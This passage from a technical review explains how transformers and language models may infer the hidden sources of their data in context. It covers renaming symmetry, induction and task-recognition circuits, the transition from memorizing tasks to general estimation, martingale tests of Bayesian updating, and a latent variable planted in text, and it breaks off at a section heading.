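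The circle does not depend on texts that mention two months together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all such co-occurrences from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Other words carry the same information: "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, while adding the numbers "one" to "seventeen" was not.

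Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that makes each seasonal word more or less likely. Averaging over the year makes the association between two words depend only on how far apart their seasons are. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the waves. Models can therefore learn to represent a hidden variable of the process that generated their data just from which words appear together.

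However, this explains the geometry of knowledge stored in the weights, not learning from a prompt, because the statistics come from the whole training set and the theory gives each word one fixed vector. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer, which their theory does not explain. The symmetry also holds only for pair statistics, not for whole texts, since moving every month in a text forward by one would put Christmas in January.

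### Renaming and the pattern of sameness

Suppose that consistently renaming the tokens never changes a sequence's probability. For any renaming π, which swaps tokens for other tokens one to one, the best predictor then satisfies

P(π(next) | π(context)) = P(π(context), π(next)) / P(π(context)) = P(context, next) / P(context) = P(next | context)

So if we rename the tokens in the context, the predictor has to rename its predictions in the same way. After "A B A", it must give B the same probability that it gives Y after "X Y X". It must also give C and D equal probabilities after "A B A", because swapping C and D leaves the context unchanged. Such a predictor can use only information about which positions in the context hold the same token.

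The symmetry rules out any knowledge about particular tokens. Every token is equally likely before any context arrives, so a model can do better than uniform guessing only by learning from the context. The symmetry does not determine that B comes next. B is likely if the data consist of repeating pairs, but impossible if no pair ever repeats.

In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) built language models that give the same probability to any two texts with the same pattern of letters, such as "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke". They gave each token a new random vector for every training sequence and used that vector wherever the token appeared in the sequence.

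We can think of each naming as a hidden source that the model has to infer. In one of the paper's examples, a language has only two sentences, ababab and babbbb. An ordinary predictor that has seen "aba" predicts b with certainty. If the names of the letters are unknown, abaaaa is also possible, so the predictor gives a and b equal probabilities. If the next letter is b, the rest of the sentence is certain.

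In this example, not knowing the names adds one bit to the total loss. More generally, d tokens have d! possible namings, so averaging over them cannot reduce a sequence's probability by more than a factor of d!. The total extra loss is therefore at most log₂(d!) bits, however long the text. This is about 716 bits for a vocabulary of 128 characters, but more than 400,000 bits for one of 32,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues proved that the average difference between these predictions and an ordinary model's shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

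In practice, the gap between lexinvariant and ordinary transformers shrank quickly with context when the vocabulary was small. After 511 characters of text from the Pile, the lexinvariant model had a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary one. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so these are about 1.76 bits and 1 bit per character. The gap shrank faster on program code and much more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

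Huang and colleagues then trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the real identity of each character from the model's activations. By the end of a sequence, the probe recovered the mapping with 99.6% precision. In one text, z replaced b. At first, "zat" could have meant "bat", "hat", "cat" or "mat", but the probe's probabilities narrowed to b as words such as "zackward" appeared. This resembles Bayesian inference about which letter each character stands for, although the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe recovers.

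Lexinvariant models were also about four times as accurate as ordinary ones, on average, at tasks with arbitrary symbols. For example, lexinvariant models trained on characters from the Pile looked up a symbol in a table in the prompt with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for ordinary models. But Huang and colleagues consider full lexinvariance impractical, because the prompt would have to supply everything the model needs to know about words.

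### How symmetry shapes training

Renaming symmetry also limits what training can change in a network. An attention head compares tokens using a table with one score for each pair of tokens. If no renaming changes the table, all pairs of identical tokens must have the same score, and so must all pairs of different tokens. The head can then test only whether two tokens are the same, which is the comparison an induction head needs.

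D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that if a simplified transformer starts with symmetric weights, such as all zeros, idealized training on data with renaming symmetry keeps the weights symmetric. Real networks, however, start with random weights, and the symmetry does not determine which positions a head will compare. The paper's experiments used data from randomly chosen Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the last few. The trained transformers compared these last few tokens with earlier stretches of the sequence. They gave the most weight to full matches but also used partial ones, which helps when full matches are rare.

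Natural language has only part of this symmetry. "Alan" often precedes "Turing", so renaming "Alan" changes the probabilities. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied how such fixed associations compete with learning from context. In the task, a two-layer transformer had to complete pairs that had appeared earlier in the sequence. Some tokens were rare and had no fixed partner, while the others had a usual partner but sometimes appeared with a different one.

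The network memorized the usual pairs first. This weakened the training signal for its induction circuit, because it could now answer many questions without looking at the context. The fraction of the signal that remains is

r + (1 − r)v

where r is the share of rare tokens and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If r is 0.1 and v is 0.2, only 28% of the signal remains. The signal also grows roughly in proportion to how often the relevant pair appears in the context, as long as most of the context is irrelevant. This gives a mechanism for Chan and colleagues' finding that bursts and rare items promote in-context learning.

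Experimenters can also restore the symmetry during training. In *Dual Process Learning* (2024), resetting all token vectors at regular intervals made memorized associations unreliable. Models trained this way kept the ability to learn from context even when the tokens were new to them.

### Algebra with changing symbols

Copying is the simplest way for a model to use repeated tokens. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers can learn more than copying when tokens have no fixed meaning. They used groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set and obeys certain rules. The hours on a clock, for example, form a group under addition.

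Each training sequence contained up to 200 facts such as "kc = f", written using a set of 16 letters. The letters stood for different elements in every sequence, so a model could learn their meanings only from the surrounding facts. The main model had four layers and trained on cyclic groups, which work like clocks with 3 to 10 hours, and on the symmetries of triangles, squares and pentagons.

Copying an earlier fact is enough for many questions, so Todd and colleagues also tested questions for which neither the fact nor its reversed form had appeared. Given enough other facts, the model was almost always right. They found three main strategies beyond copying a fact exactly:

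- **Reversed copying.** If "ck = f" has appeared, the model answers "kc =" with f. A single attention head does most of both kinds of copying, and it copies even when the order matters and the answer is wrong.
- **Recognizing the identity.** Every group has an identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition. If "dc = c" has appeared, d is the identity, so "dp =" must be p. One head raises the probability of both letters in the question, and another lowers the probability of the identity.
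- **Cancellation.** In a group, combining x with two different elements never gives the same result. If a group consists of a, b and c, and the model has seen "aa = b" and "ab = c", then "ac =" must be a. The model tracks which letters belong to the group and excludes those that it has already seen as answers to similar questions.

Todd and colleagues tested these explanations by intervening on the activations. For cancellation, they found a 16-dimensional subspace that represents which letters belong to the group. When they replaced the activations in this subspace with those from another sequence, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. A second subspace represents which answers to exclude.

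The model also gave nearly perfect answers for eight-element groups that were not in its training data. It did well on some structures that obey only some of the group rules, worse on others, and very poorly on magmas, which need only an operation that combines two elements into a third. This suggests that the model relies on rules that all groups share rather than on stored tables for the training groups. An ideal predictor for the training data would work out which training group and which naming of its elements were in use, and would have no reason to consider any other group.

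The model scored only about 60% with 50 facts and 57% with 100 on a test set of questions that require chaining facts together with the associative rule, (xy)z = x(yz). If it had identified the group and the meaning of each letter, it could have answered without chaining. This is further evidence that good performance on new sources may come from general rules for using the context rather than from full inference about the source.

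Networks that learn arithmetic with fixed number tokens often place the numbers on circles, like the months. Todd and colleagues' model developed symbolic rules instead, and renaming symmetry helps explain why. Under a shift symmetry, pairs of nearby months can still have different statistics from pairs of distant ones, but if every renaming is allowed, all pairs of different tokens have the same statistics. The token vectors then cannot usefully store any particular arrangement, so the model has to find the relations in each sequence.

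Some evidence suggests that language models also work with patterns apart from particular words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama3-70B completes abstract patterns. It identifies attention heads in early layers that turn tokens into abstract variables according to how the tokens relate to each other. Heads in middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers retrieve the token it stands for. Unlike the algebra model, Llama3-70B was trained on ordinary text, in which most words keep their meanings.

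### Equivalent representations can look different

A network can behave symmetrically even if its weights don't look symmetric. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, trained transformers to classify a new item from labelled examples in the prompt. Reordering the examples or the items' features should not change the answer, and renaming the labels should change the answer only by renaming it in the same way. The trained weights showed little sign of these symmetries.

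They then trained a second version that randomly rearranged features and labels inside every layer, which forced each layer to respect the symmetries. Its weights had a simple, regular structure, but it made almost the same predictions as the first. Averaged over five training runs, the two versions' probabilities for the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98. Someone looking only at the original weights could easily have missed the simple method behind these predictions.

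Symmetry can also mislead researchers who compare activations. A common method is to record a network's activations for a set of inputs and calculate how similar they are for every pair of inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that if the inputs have a symmetry, two networks can give different tables of similarities without representing the inputs in functionally different ways.

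Their simplest example has four artificial neurons whose preferred directions on a circle are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds to half the circle. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, inputs at 0 and 90 degrees activate different neurons, so the similarity between the two sets of responses is zero. Turning all four directions by 45 degrees raises the similarity to 1/2. In both cases, a linear map can recover the input perfectly from the neurons' responses.

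The same thing happened when Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct rotated versions of an image. The networks' preferred angles settled at different offsets. The larger the difference in offset between two networks, the less similar their representations appeared (r = −0.91), although the offset had no clear relation to reconstruction error. The effect was weaker when many neurons with broad responses covered the circle. They also cite studies of the opposite problem, in which very different systems appear similar.

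Linear probes avoid this problem when the same quantity is linearly readable from both networks. In the four-neuron example, separate probes fitted to each network would recover the direction equally well, whatever the offset. But a probe needs a target, so researchers need some idea of what a network might represent before they can use one.

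## Whether trained models infer as Bayes' rule prescribes

If in-context learning is inference about the source of a sequence, a model's predictions should match those of a predictor that follows Bayes' rule. To make this comparison, we have to choose a prior, the probability the predictor gives each possible source before seeing any tokens. Two predictors that follow Bayes' rule exactly can still disagree if they start from different priors.

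### Identifying a source or estimating one

A Markov chain is a process in which the next token depends only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities describes it completely, with one row for each current token and one column for each next token. Suppose an experimenter draws K such tables at random, and every training sequence comes from one of these K chains. A model could then predict in two ways, which correspond to Cagnetta and Christensen's specialized and general predictors:

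- It could identify the chain, with a prior that covers only the K training chains, and predict from a table stored in its weights.
- It could estimate the chain from the transitions in the context, with a prior that covers every table the experimenter could have drawn.

Estimation takes a simple form if each row of the table comes from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities that add up to one:

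P(next token is j | current token is i) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + Cα)

Here n_ij is the number of times j has followed i in the context, n_i is the number of times any token has followed i, and C is the size of the vocabulary. The parameter α works like an imaginary count added to every transition. With α = 1, all possible rows are equally likely before any tokens are seen.

If C = 10, α = 1, and four of the six transitions out of i so far have led to j, the estimate is (4 + 1)/(6 + 10) = 5/16, or about 0.31. The raw frequency is 4/6, but six observations are not enough to move the estimate that far from its starting value of 1/10. A token that has never followed i still has an estimated probability of 1/16.

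A predictor that identifies which training chain produced the sequence would respond differently to the same six transitions. Suppose there are only two training chains, and token j follows i with probability 0.6 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both divide the remaining probability equally among the other nine tokens, and their tables are otherwise identical. The four transitions to j favour the first chain by 6⁴ = 1,296 to 1, and the other two favour the second by about 5 to 1. The combined odds are 256 to 1 for the first chain, so the predictor gives j a probability of almost 0.6. If the sequence came from a third chain, in which the probability is 0.4, this predictor would still settle on 0.6 as the context grew, while counting would approach 0.4.

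For chains in the training set, identification needs much less context than counting. Every transition is evidence about which chain is active, whereas a counting predictor learns about row i of the transition matrix only from transitions out of state i. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated that with 128 training chains the identifying predictor came close to its best performance after about 100 tokens, while the counting predictor needed about 10,000 to become comparable.

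### What changes as the number of chains grows

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 256 tokens from K chains with ten tokens each. They compared the networks' predictions with four strategies that Park and colleagues had described in 2024:

| | From single-token frequencies | From transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a chain | Predict each token according to how often it has appeared, ignoring the current token | Use the counting formula |
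| Identify a training chain | Find the chain that best matches the frequencies, then use its table | Find the chain that best matches the transitions, then use its table |

Almost every network began by predicting from single-token frequencies. What followed depended on the number of chains:

| Training chains | Later course of training | Prediction on unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Identification, first from frequencies and gradually from transitions | Poor |
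| About 94 to 7,000 | A sudden change to counting transitions, then a slow drift to identification | Near the best possible, then worse |
| More than about 7,000 | A sudden change to counting transitions, which lasts | Near the best possible |

The upper boundary is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the start of the counting stage until a network's training loss fell below the level that counting can reach. This time grew with the number of chains, and a curve fitted to these times went to infinity near 7,000 chains. A second extrapolation, from the fraction of chains that networks had memorized, gave about 5,000.

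The two strategies based on transitions use different circuits. Counting uses a statistical induction head, which averages over the tokens that followed all earlier occurrences of the current token, and so outputs the frequency of each successor.

Identification uses what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head:

1. The first attention layer and the first MLP turn each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector.
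2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole context. The average is called a task vector.
3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current token and produces the transition probabilities.

Averaging over pairs suits Bayes' rule because a sequence's log-probability under a chain is a sum with one term per transition. Linear probes also suggested that the task vector encodes the probabilities of the K chains, not the transition counts.

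To test whether the network uses this task vector, Gibson and colleagues took it from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table. The network therefore uses its representation of the source, and its predictions improve with context as a result. Ray and colleagues' experiment with two sources had found such a representation but had not shown that the network used it.

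This is good evidence for the fourth premise when sequences come from training sources. But a network that identifies sources has no suitable table to retrieve for an unseen chain. The networks that predicted unseen chains well did so by counting, which requires knowing that the data are Markov chains but doesn't require a stored list of them.

A network can have a task vector without having memorized its sources. When trained on many chains, a simplified network without an induction head could predict unseen chains well using a task vector with about 100 dimensions, one for each possible transition. With few training chains, the same network learned to identify them, although it had room to store the transition frequencies instead.

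### Why the boundaries lie where they do

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary to competition between two circuits during training. The counting circuit forms in about the same number of steps regardless of the number of chains, but learning to identify chains takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever circuit lowers the loss first weakens the training signal for the other. Of 64 training runs with 94 chains, some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

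To test this explanation, they slowed the learning of the attention pattern that counting needs, and the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up the competing method, identification, by giving the second MLP the identity of the active chain, the boundary rose about tenfold.

The upper boundary seems to depend on capacity. In the simplified network, the number of chains at which identification stopped being worthwhile grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the vector reduced that number tenfold. The network therefore found it easier to tell the chains apart than to store and retrieve their tables.

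The sudden start of counting has another cause: as in other induction circuits, neither of the two attention layers is much use without the other. Two weak regularities in the data still move training towards the full circuit. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the token it was at two steps earlier, which gives the first layer a weak training signal to attend to the previous token. When Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity, attention to the previous token at first grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, and the full circuit formed later.

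### Better on new tasks than the training set requires

A similar change had already appeared in linear regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example paired an input x of eight numbers with an output y, a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights w defined the task and stayed the same throughout a sequence. Each training sequence used one of M fixed sets of weights.

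Here too there are two Bayesian predictors. The best one for the training set averages the M stored tasks, giving each a share proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples so far) / (2 × noise variance))

Ridge regression is the best method for tasks drawn from the full distribution. It fits the weights to the examples while pulling them towards zero.

A version with a single input number shows the difference. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25, the training tasks have slopes of −1 and 0.5, and the first example has x = 1 and y = 1. The squared errors are 4 and 0.25, so nearly all the weight goes to the second task, and the weighted average of the two slopes is about 0.5. Ridge regression gives xy/(x² + 0.25) = 0.8. If the true slope is 1.2, more examples will bring the ridge estimate to 1.2, but the weighted average can never exceed 0.5.

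With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the best predictor for the training set and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With the number of tasks fixed, training on more sequences per task brought the networks closer to the best predictor for the training set below this threshold, and closer to ridge regression above it.

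These networks did better on new tasks because they had not fully minimized their training loss. Riechers and colleagues' theorem about near-optimal predictors cannot explain this, since it does not determine which of several imperfect predictors training will find. The networks departed from the prior that their training set implied, and Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian". But ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with a prior that covers all possible weights.

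### A trade-off between accuracy and complexity

Why would training find the broader prior when the narrower one gives a lower loss? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer by applying Bayes' rule a second time, to the choice between the two predictors. Training data are evidence for whichever predictor has the lower loss, but simpler predictors start with an advantage:

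log odds of identifying over estimating = γ × N^(1−a) × (difference in loss) − (difference in complexity)

N is the amount of training, and γ and a are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs, then raised the compressed size to a power, which is a third fitted constant. An identifying predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours estimation. The loss term grows with N and can eventually favour identification.

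They tested the formula on estimating the contents of urns from draws, on linear regression and on classification. They assumed that a network's output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds. With only three constants fitted for each kind of task, the formula accounted for the networks' predictions throughout training, including in conditions left out of the fit. In regression, the average R² was 0.97.

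The formula also predicts that the time before a network changes from estimation to identification grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this in the urn experiments. Networks with wider MLPs memorized more readily, and fitting the formula to them gave a smaller penalty for complexity.

This account conflicts with the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that, above their threshold number of tasks, a network only gets closer to the general solution. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorization even with many tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen expected such a drift unless something limits it. The upper boundary found by Gibson and colleagues would be such a limit, set by what the network can store. That boundary is an extrapolation, so long training runs with more than 7,000 chains would be a useful test.

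Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Almost any behaviour can count as Bayesian if we choose the prior after observing it, so the support for their account comes from how much it predicts with three constants. The account has been tested in settings where two predictors are enough to describe the network, and on sequences from the training tasks. Natural text probably allows many more strategies.

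### Retrieving a task and learning one

A single prior can also lead to both kinds of behaviour, one after the other in the same prompt. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) analyse regression tasks that come in groups. Each group has a typical set of weights, and the tasks in it vary around that. Examples in the prompt change an ideal predictor's belief in two ways:

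- They change the probabilities of the groups. Lin and Lee call the resulting behaviour task retrieval, because the predictor selects something that it already knows.
- They shift the estimate of the weights within each group. This is task learning, and it can take the predictor far from anything typical of its training data.

Retrieval usually comes first. Each example can multiply the odds between two groups by a similar factor, so the odds change exponentially, while the estimate within a group moves slowly if the group is narrow. For example, suppose the slopes in a group have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and the noise variance is 1. If every example has x = 1 and the outputs average 0.5, the estimated slope is

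(100 + 0.5n) / (100 + n)

after n examples. That is 0.95 after 10 examples, 0.75 after 100 and 0.55 after 1,000.

This could explain why language models' error on some tasks first rises and then falls as the prompt includes more examples. A few examples may favour the wrong group, and the error falls once there are enough to correct the estimate. The initial rise in loss on a fair coin for a model trained on many coins has a similar cause.

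Min and colleagues found in 2022 that few-shot accuracy often survives when the examples have random labels. Lin and Lee also suggest an explanation for this, which is that the examples may still be enough to retrieve a familiar task, such as judging sentiment. If so, the benefit should disappear in longer prompts, as the model starts to learn the wrong labels. Lin and Lee report this decline in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4. They say earlier studies missed it because their prompts contained too few examples.

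The analysis describes an ideal predictor, so the language-model results support it only indirectly. Still, it shows that retrieving a task and learning a new one do not have to be separate abilities, because both can follow from one application of Bayes' rule if the prior contains clusters of familiar tasks and leaves some probability for unfamiliar ones.

### An approximate method: mirror descent

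Exact Bayesian inference is often too hard to compute, even for a predictor that knows the process. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) study such a case in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. Each new token depends on one of the last m tokens, chosen at random. The same transition table applies to every sequence, so a network can store it in its weights. Sequences differ in how often each distance back is chosen, and the network has to infer these frequencies from the context.

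The best prediction is an average over all possible sets of frequencies, and no simple formula exists for it. Mirror descent is a method that improves an estimate step by step. In the version used here, each step multiplies every frequency by a positive factor and rescales the results, so that they remain valid probabilities. A single step works as follows:

1. Start by assuming that every distance is equally likely.
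2. For each past token, calculate how likely each distance is to have produced it. If the token has probability 0.6 after the token one step back and 0.2 after the token two steps back, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25.
3. Average these shares over the sequence.
4. Give each distance a weight proportional to exp(β × its average share), where β sets how strongly the evidence counts.

For example, if the average shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and β is 5, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The prediction is then a weighted average of the rows of the transition table for the last two tokens.

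D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer transformer that performs this step exactly, and proved that the result is a first-order approximation of the best prediction. The first layer calculates the shares, the second averages them, and the third uses the weights as its attention pattern. Transformers trained from scratch had similar attention patterns and made similar predictions, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

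Such a network has learned the transition table and infers the quantity that varies between sequences, but it does not apply Bayes' rule exactly. In a strict comparison, its answer would differ from the Bayesian one even though it has learned how the data are generated.

### The martingale test

With pretrained language models, researchers usually know neither the prior nor the sources. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) proposed a test that requires neither in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* The test uses martingales, which are quantities whose expected future value equals their present value. When the order of the data does not matter, a Bayesian predictor's probability for the next observation is a martingale, as long as the predictor itself generates the future observations.

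Take a predictor that starts with no preference among possible coins and has seen three heads in four flips. Its probability of heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Now let it generate the next flip from its own prediction and update:

| Generated flip | Probability of this flip | New probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| Tails | 1/3 | 4/7 |

The average new probability is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before, because the generated flip contains no new information about the coin. A predictor that overreacted to heads by moving to 3/4 instead of 5/7 would have an average of 0.69. If it kept generating flips and overreacting, its predictions would drift towards heads.

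Falck and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models 50 coin flips, had them generate more, and compared the results with a Bayesian predictor's. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often did not. The models left that range more often when they generated 100 flips. On numbers from a normal distribution, all the models in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

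Falck and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as they see more data. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. They concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues acknowledge that long generated sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step has a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. They therefore relied mainly on short sequences. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less consistent than GPT-3.

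### What a failed test rules out

Drift means that a model's distribution over sequences is not exchangeable. It does not mean that the model violates the laws of probability, since any model that generates one token at a time defines a consistent distribution over whole sequences. Even a perfect predictor of the Zero-One-Random process would fail the test, because after 01 the next token is a 1 with probability 1/2, but the token after that is certain to be a 0. Language models learn from text, where a row of 0s and 1s may well follow a pattern. Some of the drift on coin flips could therefore come from a reasonable prior about text rather than from faulty updating.

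A model can make real errors in updating and still have learned the sources. In the earlier example of two coins with heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the correct odds for the first coin after three heads and a tail are 16 to 1. A network that gave each flip only 80% of its proper weight as evidence would arrive at about 9 to 1, and would predict heads with a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.76. It would violate Bayes' rule even though it had learned both coins' probabilities and used the flips to tell them apart.

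A predictor can pass the martingale test without having learned anything. For example, one that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 passes because its predictions never drift. It is Bayesian, with a prior that puts probability 1 on the coin being fair. The test measures whether predictions are consistent with each other, so it can refute exact inference about exchangeable data, but it cannot show whether a network has learned the process.

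### How much the departures cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply to the critics by measuring departures from Bayes' rule in bits of prediction loss. They accept that a model whose predictions change when the same examples appear in a different order is not performing exact Bayesian inference. But they prove that the average cost has two parts:

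average excess loss = excess loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using a single order

Suppose the Bayesian probability is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.4 for the other. The average of the two predictions equals the Bayesian probability, so all the excess loss comes from using a single order. This excess is only about 0.03 bits, even though the two predictions differ by 20 percentage points.

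Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on random sequences of two or four symbols. To avoid extreme probabilities, they mixed each prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution. After 256 symbols, the excess loss per prediction was:

| Model | Two symbols | Four symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 bits | 0.039 bits |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.011 bits | 0.022 bits |

The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, especially in short contexts. The comparison is meaningful because raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

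These excess losses are small compared with the one bit that a fair coin flip carries. But by the 1/(2ℓ) law for many coins, an ideal predictor loses only about 0.003 bits per flip after 256 flips because it does not know the coin exactly, and the smaller model's excess over that predictor is about seven times as large. In regression, where the model had to predict the next digit, the 7B model's excess was larger still, at 0.13 bits after 100 examples with one input variable and 0.32 bits with two.

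Drift may also fade as a model generates more answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities of the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the early shift disappeared when the context began with five answers that the model had given independently. Fine-tuning the model to be consistent with itself also reduced drift without lowering accuracy.

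Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. Their test is also less relevant to the question of hidden sources, because the model receives no new observations and conditions only on its own answers. It shows that a model can become more consistent, which does not mean that the model gets better at inferring what produced its data.

The clearest recent failure to follow Bayes' rule comes from networks trained on data whose order is irrelevant. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. They trained transformers on records of past choices and rewards, in most cases to predict the best option. With unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful network, this training in theory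 leads to Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

A Bayesian player's choice should depend only on a summary of the record, such as how many times each option was chosen and its total reward. Chen, Du and colleagues changed the records in ways that preserved this summary and found that the networks' choices changed systematically. Networks that also predicted rewards, and could therefore generate their own future records, failed the martingale test as well. The networks were not trained on text, so a prior learned from ordinary text cannot explain these failures.

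Yet the networks' decisions often earned nearly as much reward as Thompson sampling. The networks had learned enough about the problems to choose well, even though they did not update as an exact Bayesian player would. Chen, Du and colleagues also tried networks designed to ignore the order of the record. These still departed from Bayes' rule, so sensitivity to order cannot be the only reason the networks' inference does so.

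## From synthetic data to language models and new tasks

Most of the networks in these experiments learned from processes that a researcher can write down in a few lines. The fourth premise concerns language models and few-shot tasks that may not appear in their training text. That text depends on countless unknown hidden variables, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for an observer of ordinary English. Researchers have therefore added a known variable to text, prompted pretrained models with data from a known process, or changed the training data.

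### A hidden variable planted in text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used the language model Gemma-2-2B to write 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, steering the model's activations along one of eight directions at every token. Jerpelea took eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of directions that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text, and arranged them in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 or changed to one of its two neighbours, so each lasted about 20 tokens on average. The documents look like ordinary text, but the active direction is a hidden variable with eight states that influences them throughout.

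Running Gemma under each of the eight directions gives the probability of every token in every state. These probabilities and the ring's transition probabilities are enough to update the exact belief after each token, as for any HMM.

Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone and fitted a linear probe from its activations to these beliefs. On new documents, the probe reached an R² of 0.49 at the best layer, and the state it rated most probable was the true one 57.7% of the time. Using the exact beliefs, which require access to Gemma, gives 76.2%, and guessing would give 12.5%.

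A control network trained on text with the same eight directions, each lasting just as long, but each direction could change to any of the other seven instead of only to its neighbours. On the same documents, this network reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52%. Most of the probe's success therefore comes from recognizing the directions and predicting that they will continue. Only the gap of 0.08 between the two networks can show that the first one learned which states follow which.

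The gap should be small, because the order of the states matters only for a short time after each change. Suppose two observers know that the variable has just left state 3. The one who knows about the ring gives states 2 and 4 a probability of 1/2 each, while the one who expects jumps to any state gives each 1/7. After enough tokens, both can identify the new state from the text. Jerpelea also compared the two networks on tokens before the first change in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help. Their scores were almost identical, so the network trained on the ring was not simply better at recognizing the eight directions.

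The experiment also examined how the network arranges the eight states themselves, rather than its beliefs about them. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens before the first change, because after a change, traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, could produce a ring by themselves. Eight states can be arranged around a circle in 2,520 orders, and a circle in the true order fitted the averages best. In the control networks, the true order ranked near the middle.

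This circle accounts for 38% of the variance between the averages. The mean share over all possible orders of the eight points is 2/7, or about 29%, because the points vary in seven dimensions and a circle uses two. The circle is therefore only part of how the network arranges the states. It resembles the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues traced to a symmetry in word statistics, except that here the experimenter put the symmetry into the data.

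Each token gave only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the planted variable, and the network had to track that variable alongside everything else in the text, as factored representations would allow. This is good evidence that belief tracking is not limited to toy languages, but Jerpelea did not change the activations to test whether the network uses the beliefs.

### Numbers from a distribution

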